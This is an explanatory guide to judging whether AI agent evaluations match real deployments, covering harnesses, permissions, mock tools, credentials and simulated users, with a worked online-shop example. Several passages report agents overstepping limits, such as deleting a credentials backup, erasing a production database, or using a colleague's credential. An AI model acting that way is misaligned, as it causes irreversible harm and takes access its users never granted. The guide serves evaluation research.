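# How to judge whether AI agent tests match the intended deployment and cover high-consequence permissions

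## What a passed agent evaluation claims

An agent evaluation tests an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as write. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to read a file, run a command or issue a refund. Companies run these evaluations before they release or change an agent, and usually report the result as a pass rate, such as 480 successes in 500 cases. Other people then rely on that number to decide whether to use the agent, what to connect it to and how closely to watch it.

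A developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent fixes it but also rewrites, without being asked, a configuration file that the live service loads at start-up. In an evaluation, the request, a copy of the project's files and a rule for success make up a scenario, or test case. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls, manages its turns and applies its limits. The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether a run passed. Here the scorer is a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the function now returns the right dates. The run passes because the function does, and the tests don't check the configuration file.

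The agent could alter that file because it had permission to. For testing purposes, a permission is any action the running system would let the agent take, whatever its instructions say. The developer's request covered one function, but the harness allowed writes to every file in the project.

Real coding tests work much like this one. SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most used, consists of bug reports from popular Python projects. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones. (Even the requested fix is not certain: Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a finding that agents could pass 5.2% of its tasks without a correct solution.)

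In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer that also checks the surrounding files. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of junk, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the live system's credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The task counted as done because the junk was gone. Qu and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation, since the agent was clearly able to do the task. They also cite damage outside tests, including a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and its backup in 2026.

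Most overreach in ordinary work is far milder. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 10.20% of those episodes the agent had gone beyond the request, sometimes by making wider edits than a narrow task called for. About 90% of all the episodes wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no other harm. Only eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, though a language model assigned these severity labels and matched experts' labels in just 64% of a checked sample. Tang and colleagues do not take the low figure as evidence that the agents are safe, because developers were there to catch mistakes as they happened, and no one is there to do so when an agent works in the background.

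### Testing a model and testing a deployed system

A model test feeds in a prompt and judges the text that comes out. A deployed agent's behavior depends on its deployment configuration, which is the exact model, prompts, harness, tools, credentials, data, safeguards and human approvals in use. Changing any of these can change what the agent does. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Anthropic likewise holds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

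A model can refuse in words and still misbehave once it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared identical prompts with and without tools, and found that violation rates rose from zero without tools to as high as 85% with them. Part of that increase follows from the design, since a model without tools cannot carry out any operation. The better evidence is that agents performed forbidden operations in response to prompts that had drawn fully compliant refusals from the model without tools.

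Results also depend on the harness, even between two harnesses that both give the model tools. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on the same 500 scenarios in four coding harnesses. The model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. Unfinished work does not seem to explain the low rate, since the model completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The benchmark runs agents with their permission gate disabled, so the 27.7% does not describe Claude Code with the gate on. Still, if a company tested the model in OpenHands and shipped it in a more permissive harness, its result would be valid only for the OpenHands version.

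The opposite mistake is also possible. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a poor model result does not mean every product using the model is unsafe, because a product's access controls may stop a bad action before it does harm. In both cases, the reader needs what they call evidence transfer, an argument that a result from one configuration still holds for another, given what has changed between them.

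### From risk to decision

Palia and colleagues at Microsoft describe the reasoning behind an evaluation as a chain that runs from a product risk to the evaluation instrument, the evidence it produces, the scope of the claim and finally the safety decision. Each step needs its own argument, and a score cannot replace a missing argument.

For the agent that fixed the date function, the risk is that it changes something outside the request and takes down the live service. The instrument is a set of bug-fix scenarios with unit tests, and the evidence is 480 passes in 500. The claim is that the agent edits code safely, and the decision is to let it commit changes without human review. The first step in this chain, from risk to instrument, fails because the unit tests check nothing outside the request. A perfect pass rate or ten times as many scenarios would not fix that. A scorer that compared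 the changed files with the request would fix it, but the claim could still be too broad, for example if the test projects contained no live configuration for the agent to damage.

Palia and colleagues describe six challenges along the chain:

1. Generic lists of model harms can miss the harms that a product's own workflow makes possible, such as a wrong dosage in a fluent and otherwise accurate clinical note.
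2. The test has to reproduce the conditions that matter to the claim, and a simulated tool may lack the access controls that dominate the behaviour of the real one.
3. Scenarios designed to provoke failures can prove that a failure is possible without giving any estimate of how common it is.
4. An agent's message that it has issued a refund does not prove that money moved, so somebody has to check the resulting state of the system (and whether the agent had authority to change it).
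5. A product may inherit a model's weakness without inheriting the rate at which a model test found it, or the conclusion that the testers drew from that rate.
6. The amount of evidence that is enough depends on the decision: one verified severe failure can justify a fix, while a release may call for outcome tests, controls and monitoring.

Palia and colleagues synthesized practitioners' experience and earlier research, and they say their work is not a systematic empirical study. They checked their list of challenges against twelve illustrative products, chosen for breadth, from coding and customer support to legal review. The risks they attach to these products are analytical examples, not observed incidents. The list may therefore be incomplete, and it doesn't show how often each problem spoils a real evaluation. Their proposed remedy, a written record that ties one claim to one decision,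 is also untested. Some of the individual challenges are supported by measurements, though. For example, the swing from 1.1% to 27.7% between harnesses is a good reason to take evidence transfer seriously.

### Finding failures, comparing versions, estimating frequency

A pass rate also depends on what the testers want to learn. They may want to find failures, to compare two versions of an agent, or to estimate how often failures will occur in use, and these aims call for different scenarios.

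Testers who want to find failures write a targeted test set, with scenarios that reach chosen permissions or conditions, however rare these are in use. A single verified failure is a useful result, but the failure rate is much less useful because it depends on which scenarios the testers chose. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions, cut them off partway and steered the continuation towards one of three temptations. In the first, the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. In the second, the file that the agent must edit is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions and never requests a change. Across three current models, the rate of overstepping ranged from 1% to 94%, and the kind of scenario largely determined its order of magnitude.

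To compare versions, testers must keep the scenarios, harness and scorer the same. Hard scenarios suit this purpose because scenarios that every version passes don't reveal differences between them. OpenAI, for instance, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenging requests and reported safer responses from the newer model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken a mismatched comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

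Published comparisons sometimes use mismatched test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, gives Astra 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain. Even a matched comparison holds only for the scenarios tested. In the audits by Lim and Neo, each of the three models had the highest rate of overstepping on a different temptation.

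An estimate of frequency requires a test set whose scenarios occur in the same proportions as the agent will encounter in use. Palia and colleagues add that it also requires a defined population, a method of sampling from it, a model of how often users will be exposed to the risk, and a clear denominator.

The 27.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code can reasonably be compared with the 1.1% for OpenHands, but it doesn't estimate how often Claude Code oversteps at work. Qu and colleagues checked each candidate scenario against three scripted behaviours (cautious, moderate and overeager) and admitted it only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. A routine request with nothing nearby to damage fails this check, so the benchmark excludes it.

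The sessions that Tang and colleagues collected come closer to providing such an estimate, but they still fall short. Their 10.20% of 16,118 episodes is about 1,640, or roughly 8 per 100 sessions. That count excludes oversteps that the developer missed or quietly undid, as well as breaches of explicit instructions, which are in a separate category. It also covers a different mix of agents, so one figure cannot be converted into the other. OpenAI gives a similar warning about a set of deliberately difficult safety tests, whose error rates it calls "not representative of average production traffic".

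The opposite misreading of a pass is more dangerous, and treats a frequency estimate as a claim that no serious failure exists. Suppose an agent makes no harmful edits in 500 bug fixes that fairly sample a team's past work. That is decent evidence about ordinary bug fixes. But if only two of the 500 projects contained live credentials, the agent had only two chances to misuse them, so the result is almost no evidence about credentials.

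A reader should therefore check two things about any passed evaluation. The first is whether the test conditions, including the prompts, matched the deployment. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a block of text that stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the block raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect may be smaller in a broader mix of scenarios. For another model, GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 once other features varied as well. If the test prompts spell out the limits and real users do not, the test was easier than the deployment. The second thing to check is whether the agent could have done serious harm in the test. If the test environment held no credentials to leak and no live file to overwrite, the agent would have passed on those points however it behaved.

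## Comparing the test conditions with the intended deployment

A reader needs a description of the deployment before checking whether a test matched it. A phrase like "customer support agent" is too vague because it leaves out what the agent can access, who checks its work and which version is running. Without these details, the test can differ from live use on any of them without anyone noticing.

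### Describing the deployment

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose a standard form for such a description. They wrote the form for banks but think it could work in other fields if experts there redefined the part that describes the setting. Three of the paper's six authors have posts at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

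An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployment configuration. It records the model, harness, tools, credentials and hosting environment, the person accountable for the agent, and when the configuration was in force. Hsu and colleagues chose to profile each configuration separately because the same product can do far more damage with live credentials than with read-only ones in an isolated test environment.

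The Profile makes a single claim, that the agent works reliably inside a stated boundary. For a deployment $D$, the boundary is

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

The autonomy tier, $T$, expresses how much the agent does without a person:

- T0: the agent can only read or suggest.
- T1: a person starts each action.
- T2: the agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action.
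- T3: the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.
- T4: nobody approves actions at the time. Software blocks anything outside the agent's limits, and if the agent cannot continue, the system falls back to a safe state that someone has tested.

If nobody has specified the limits or the fallback, the deployment is "unprofiled" and no claim of reliability is available.

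The tier depends on how reviewers behave as well as on the system's settings. A system that requires human approval counts as T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers spend time on proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. Hsu and colleagues class the system as T3 if reviewers approve everything by reflex. They also suggest testing the reviewers by occasionally inserting wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

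The operational design domain, $O$, is the setting in which the agent is meant to work: the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The term comes from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on the road and the weather. An agent should detect when a request falls outside its domain and stop, refuse or pass the request on. The lists $A^+$ and $A^-$ contain the permitted and prohibited actions, which Hsu and colleagues grade by how hard they are to undo. The control envelope, $C$, is everything that constrains the agent, such as spending caps on its tools, approval steps in the harness and limits on network access.

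Each part of this claim can be false. For example, the agent may keep working outside its domain, its credentials may allow actions that are not on the permitted list, or a safeguard may be documented but missing from the running system.

One of the worked examples is a coding agent at tier T2. It may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them for review within a bank's internal software. It may not merge or deploy changes, change access controls or read secrets. A person approves every merge, the agent's credential is narrow, and the harness logs everything. The claim lasts for one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. The company in the previous section that wanted its agent to commit changes without review could not rely on this claim, because the claim depends on a person approving every merge.

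A company can complete a Profile at Level 1 without running any tests, by compiling it from its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Autonomy, domain, actions and controls each get their own level. The headline level is the lowest of the four, so careful testing of the controls doesn't raise it if the autonomy tier is untested.

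The Profile is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues have yet to show that two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, which is the first goal of their planned trials. A reader can already use the four parts as a checklist, because if a report leaves one blank, the reader has nothing to compare the test with on that point.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a looser description, the "intended purpose" of a system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. Its instructions, technical documentation and advertising all count as evidence of what it intends. If a provider advertises an agent that settles refunds on its own, settling refunds is part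 of the intended purpose, and a test without refunds doesn't fully cover that purpose.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, and the testing must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Providers must also set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, and these must suit that purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

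These duties do not apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A system already in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

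A shop's support agent would probably not count as high-risk. The legal definition still helps a reader find where a provider describes the intended use, but that description can be self-serving. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, notes that the concept of intended purpose comes from product-safety law and fits general-purpose AI awkwardly, and that some providers already exclude high-risk uses in their terms to limit their obligations. The stated purpose may therefore be narrower than customers' actual use, and a reader should compare the test with the actual use wherever the two differ.

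### The shop agent and its test

In an invented example, an online shop's support agent handles 50,000 conversations a month. It has permission to do eight things: search help pages, look up orders, read customer records, draft replies, change delivery addresses, send email, issue refunds, and close an account and erase its data. Nobody approves these actions in advance. When the agent cannot resolve a request, it hands the conversation to staff, which makes it a T3 system on the scale above.

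The shop's evaluation report gives a pass rate of 97%, or 388 of 400 scenarios, each run once. The tests used simulated customers and replaced the payment system with a mock refund tool that accepted every request. Staff wrote the scenarios from the shop's help pages.

The table compares the test with the live shop. "Easier" means the agent would pass the test more often than it would succeed in live use.

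| Condition | In the live shop | In the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Whatever customers ask | Scenarios that staff wrote from help pages | Easier |
| Data | Duplicate accounts, part-delivered orders | One tidy record per customer | Easier |
| Tools | A payment system that can refuse or time out | A mock refund tool that accepts everything | Easier to finish tasks, but may overstate wrong refunds |
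| Credentials | Enough for all eight permissions | Not stated | Unknown |
| Safeguards | Staff take over when the agent asks | No staff took part | Unknown for handovers |
| Length | Some conversations run to dozens of messages | At most ten customer messages | Easier |
| Version | The configuration now running | The model's name, with no version or date | Unknown |

Three of the seven entries are "unknown". Statistical analysis of the 400 results can't fill them in, so the reader has to ask the shop.

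### Tasks and data

Staff who write scenarios from help pages tend to write questions that the help pages answer. Real customers also leave out the order number, make two requests in one message, or ask about something nobody foresaw, so these scenarios are usually easier than live work. Test scenarios can also be harder than live work if the testers collected only complaints that the previous system failed to resolve.

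The mix of tasks matters as much as the difficulty of each one. The shop's report gives no breakdown, but suppose that 360 of the 400 scenarios were simple requests and 40 were problem orders, such as lost parcels. Suppose also that the agent passed 356 of the simple requests and 32 of the problem orders, which adds up to 388. Its failure rate is then 1.1% on simple requests and 20% on problem orders. If problem orders make up 30% of live conversations, the expected failure rate is

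$$0.7 \times 1.1\% + 0.3 \times 20\% \approx 6.8\%$$

That is about 3,400 failed conversations a month, whereas the headline rate of 3% would imply 1,500. The agent's failure rate on each type of request is the same in both calculations. To do this calculation for a real agent, a reader needs the results for each type of request and each type's share of live traffic.

Public benchmarks can be even further from a particular deployment. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the work people do in 1,016 US occupations. A language model matched each task in a sample of about 10,000 to entries in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. On 90 examples that people also checked, agreement was about 90%.

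The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work, even though Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. They suggest that developers favour work that is easy to specify and check. The benchmarks largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

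Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop, a benchmark in which agents shop online, has 12,251 tasks but covers just 8.7% of the work domains, while GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covers 47.8%. These percentages measure breadth across the whole economy, though, and a narrow benchmark can still suit a narrow deployment. The shop should worry if its supplier's evidence consists mainly of coding scores, because those show little about how the agent deals with an angry customer.

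*JobBench* (2026) bases its tasks on surveys, also organised around O\*NET, in which workers said which of their tasks they would like to hand over and how they would want to work with an AI. These preferences are a better guide to demand than ease of checking, but they describe an occupation in general rather than the requests that one shop receives.

Another approach is to start from what companies need. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from companies' own requirements, identifies three ways in which production work differs from benchmark work:

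- Benchmarks have explicit goals, while production tasks have constraints that outsiders can't see.
- Benchmarks usually apply one fixed measure, while experts at a company judge the work by several.
- Benchmarks stay the same after release, while a company's needs change.

The best configuration averaged 64.41 on these tasks in April 2026, and newer models may do better. Readers can't tell from the score alone how much of the difficulty came from those three differences.

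A company can also generate tests from its own systems. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) automates this process, from collecting the servers that connect an agent to its tools to generating goals and scoring the results. In its general version, 24 models attempted 750 tasks, and a model got credit for a task only if it succeeded on all three tries. The best model solved 51% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any model. For the shop, tests like these would match the tools well but the customers' requests less well, because they start from what the tools can do rather than what people ask for.

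Many teams have no formal test set to examine. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. They report that 75% of teams did without formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. The survey ended in October 2025 and probably over-represents the researchers' own professional networks, so the share may be different now. Feedback from live users has the advantage of being based on real tasks, although nobody can repeat the test.

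Tidy data also usually makes a test easier. In the shop's test, each simulated customer had one account and one complete order. In the live shop, two customers may share a name, or one customer may have two accounts and an order that arrived in three parcels. If the test has no similar records, it can't reveal whether the agent would confuse them and refund the wrong one. Hsu and colleagues say a balanced test set should cover conditions such as outdated and inconsistent data, unclear instructions, and tool or network failures. The quickest check is to ask for a few complete scenarios, including the records behind them. If every field is complete and every name is different, the data is probably invented.

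### Tools, credentials and safeguards

The mock refund tool can make the agent look better or worse than it would in the shop. It makes tasks easier to finish because the agent never has to explain a refusal or recover from an error. When a live payment system times out, the refund may or may not have gone through, and an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. This never happened in the test because the mock never timed out. However, a live payment system may reject a refund that is larger than the original payment, while the mock lets it through, so the test may count wrong refunds that would never have happened in the shop.

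A careful report states which tools were live and which were mocks. If it doesn't, the run logs can help, because a tool that never returns an error in hundreds of calls is probably a mock. Testers have good reason to use mocks, since a test with live tools could email real customers or delete their accounts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had reached real systems.

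Credentials are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in a transcript unless something goes wrong. If the test account cannot erase customer data, the agent cannot misuse that permission during the test, but legitimate requests also become harder to fulfill, such as when a customer wants to close an account. "Permission denied" errors in the logs are a clue, but comparing the test account's permissions directly with those of the live account is better. Written policy is no substitute for this check, since a policy may specify read-only access while the credential also allows writing. The Profile records such conflicts openly.

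A test can also be too hard or too easy if its safeguards differ from those in the deployment. With safeguards off, the agent is likely to fail more often than in protected use. The UK AI Security Institute ran its September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra this way, for example, so the results do not describe the protected version. A test is too easy if it includes a filter or an approval step that the live system lacks.

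People are part of the safeguards too. An employee who approves hundreds of proposals a day may read them less closely than a tester who knows that every decision is part of an evaluation. In the shop, the human safeguard is the handover to staff. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring, among other things, how long the person takes to respond to such a handover and what information reaches them. The shop's test had nobody to hand over to, so it can't show whether a customer with an urgent problem would have reached anyone in time.

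### Length and version

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each exchange with a customer has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is 4.9% over ten exchanges and 14% over thirty. Real errors are not independent, because an agent can correct an earlier mistake or build on it, so this calculation only illustrates why a test capped at ten messages tends to understate the risk of a serious error by the shop's agent.

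Short tests can still be realistic. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. For an agent like that, a test of fifty uninterrupted steps would be harder than the job. The report should give the limits on messages, steps and time, and explain how the testers handled runs that reached them. If the shop had dropped its longest conversations, the test would be shorter and easier than the stated limit suggests.

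A change of version can improve or worsen the result. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their prompts and evaluations become tied to one model's behavior, and that a newer model can break an agent's workflow. Some teams run an old model alongside the new one for this reason. The reader needs the exact version of the model, prompt and harness, along with the test date, and should compare these with the record of changes since. The shop's report gives only the model's name, which may have stayed the same even if the shop has rewritten the prompt several times.

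### When an exact match is impossible

No test can match a deployment exactly. Customers change from week to week, rare events may not occur during the test, and some actions are too dangerous to try on live accounts. If an exact match were required, no evaluation could support any decision.

Although the objection is right about exactness, a test only has to match the deployment on whatever affects the failure in question. For the remaining differences, the testers need a transfer argument, which explains why the test evidence still applies to the deployment. Palia and colleagues recommend judging realism separately for each risk and each claim. In their template for the argument, testers record which components match and which have changed, how those changes could affect the result, what evidence and assumptions support the transfer, and which later changes should trigger a new test.

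Whether the shop's agent shows one customer's records to another depends on how the agent checks identity, what the records tool lets it read, and how persistently people ask. A test of the claim that it does not do this should therefore use the live access rules and include customers with similar names. The mock refund tool hardly matters for this claim.

The mock is a serious problem for the claim that the agent never refunds an order twice. A double refund depends on what the agent does after a refusal or a timeout, and the test had neither. The shop can fix this without moving real money by making the mock return the same refusals and timeouts as the live payment system, in the same format, and running those scenarios again.

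When a test is harder than the deployment, a pass transfers better than a failure. Suppose the mock would have paid out any amount and the agent still never tried to refund too much. The missing limit is no reason to doubt that result, because the live system can only be stricter. If the agent did try to overpay, it has a real weakness, but the live system might have blocked some of those payments, so the test can't measure the rate of loss. This reasoning works only if the test was harder in the respect that matters; a difficult conversation about a late parcel, for example, is no evidence about overpayment.

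Testers can also misuse a transfer argument by listing every difference and declaring each one harmless. People can't reliably predict which differences matter. For example, Qu and colleagues found a large gap between two harnesses running the same model, which would have been hard to guess from a description of them. Where a change could plausibly affect the failure, measuring its effect is better than arguing about it. The shop could, for instance, run the same 50 scenarios on the tested and live versions and look for large differences in the results. If it can't do that, Palia and colleagues would have it restrict the claim to the tested version or treat the result as unsupported for the live one.

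Hsu and colleagues ask for a similar disclosure with every result, covering how closely the test matched the deployment's tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and population, along with any known differences. They accept that this only makes the gap between test and deployment visible. The disclosure is most useful when it is specific enough for someone else to dispute.

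### Using real conversations

The most direct way to match the tasks is to sample them from real conversations, or to replay old conversations through the new agent. Privacy rules often make this difficult. Palia and colleagues point out that a company may not be allowed to keep or inspect what users wrote, even after launch. Before launch, there are no conversations with the agent to sample. The shop could use old conversations between customers and its staff, but people may write differently to a machine.

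Palia and colleagues list several alternatives. A company can study users who consent, remove identifying details, or let a few authorised people work with the logs in a protected environment. It can collect only totals, if necessary with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out much about any one person. It can also generate synthetic conversations.

Each of these can remove something that the test needs. Deleting names from the shop's conversations would also delete the cases in which the agent might confuse two customers with the same name. People who consent to a study may be more patient than those who don't. Synthetic conversations contain only the kinds of difficulty that the person or model that wrote them could come up with. Palia and colleagues add that the privacy protection of synthetic conversations can also be unpredictable.

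Combining methods can work better than using any one alone. The shop could count its live conversations by topic and length, without anyone reading them, and use the totals to set the mix of scenarios. It could then write synthetic conversations for each category and compare a sample of them with real conversations, from customers who had agreed to this, to check whether the invented customers were too clear or too polite. A report based on this method should state what the privacy measures removed, because the test may have missed those conditions.

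### Agents that change too fast to describe

All of this assumes that the agent stays the same long enough for someone to describe it. Some companies now run platforms on which employees continuously build and change agents. Hsu and colleagues cite the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents. On such platforms, an agent's tools can vary between sessions, and its description may be out of date before anyone has tested the agent.

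One proposal is to describe the limits that a platform places on every agent it runs. A Platform Baseline Profile states the highest level of autonomy an agent can have, the actions that software makes unavailable, and the data that no session can reach. The platform also keeps a permanent record of each session's limits so that someone can check them afterwards. Testers then try to exceed the limits in the profile, and a single success disproves the claim for every agent on the platform.

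This considerably reduces the work, because each new agent inherits the platform's limits and only its own task has to be described. If the shop built its agent on such a platform, tests of the platform could support a claim that no agent can reach the payroll system. They would not show whether this agent refunds the right customer, because the Baseline Profile covers containment and not the quality of any agent's work. A single flaw in the platform would also undermine the claims for all its agents. Hsu and colleagues regard large-scale adversarial testing of these platforms as an unsolved problem.

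The approach depends on a controlled register of tools, but companies with older systems may find it hard to list every tool an agent can use. Hsu and colleagues recommend closely scrutinizing any deployment whose owner can't produce that list, whatever its claimed level of autonomy.

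## Checking simulated users against real users

The shop's 97% pass rate came from conversations with simulated customers. In tests like this, a language model called a user simulator usually plays the customer. If the simulator is easier to deal with than the people who write to the shop, the pass rate will be too high even when the tasks, tools and data all match the deployment.

### How a language model plays the customer

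*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the simulator an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

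The simulator opens the conversation and answers the agent's messages, but it can't see the agent's tool calls. When the simulator sends a stop signal, the conversation ends and a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. For Mei Davis, the only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the two amounts. The conversation can go differently each time, as long as it meets both requirements.

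This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks repeatedly with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity. As a side effect, the simulated customers always have fixed preferences, unlike many real customers.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can also reason badly. In one conversation, it accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking the lamp's features. They reasonably point out that real customers vary in skill and knowledge too, and that an agent has to cope with all of them. But this doesn't show that simulators and people make the same mistakes equally often. Testing that would require giving people the same tasks.

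### The same tasks with real people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the simulator. Their agent, GPT-4o, attempted all 115 retail tasks with each of four models playing the customer. It succeeded in 67.0% of them with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 percentage points. The newer model may play the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

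Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most of the groups they compared. Each person played the customer in four tasks from a pool of 18. The pool had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five runs with a simulated customer the agent completed successfully.

On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% with the simulator. These averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulator. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people and 60% with the simulator. Across all six difficulty levels, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

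The gap on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks. If researchers pick tasks because an agent failed them five times out of five, the agent will tend to do somewhat better on the next attempt, whether the customer is simulated or real. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the agent's average over all the retail tasks was higher than 60%. But with three tasks at each level, a different choice of tasks could have changed either figure.

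The simulator also matched some groups of people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. This difference in success rates remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age range were in the second group. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't attribute the difference to dialect alone. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

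Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users, and judged the user solely at fault in 62.2% of the real-user failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the real users' mistakes may come from the study's set-up, since participants can misread a task that somebody else wrote. But real customers also misunderstand questions and leave out information, and the shop's agent still has to serve them.

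### An easier customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) made a larger comparison. In it, 451 people in the United States played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. τ-bench's scorer has known flaws, but it applied the same rules to people and simulators.

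The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8%. It was below 63.6% with all four models trained specially to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the four models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, because their behaviour was not especially lifelike.

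The transcripts suggest why the agent did better with most simulators. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number. The human participant gave only a name and postcode, had to try a user ID when that failed, and later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed only three. It answered in full sentences and later confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message.

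People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves, while simulators tended to suggest another way forward. Testing an agent with these simulators therefore exposes it to few vague or irritated customers.

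More capable models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically. On a 0-to-100 index combining behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Better prompting didn't consistently make simulated users more like real ones in either study. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and disclosed less at the start, but it expressed too much doubt, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues limited their simulator's politeness, which brought its results closer to those of some groups and further from those of others.

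The size of the error from using simulated users depends on the simulator, the agent and the tasks, and on hard tasks simulated users may make the agent's score too low instead of too high. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 14 points from the shop's 97% because one simulator inflated one agent's result by that much.

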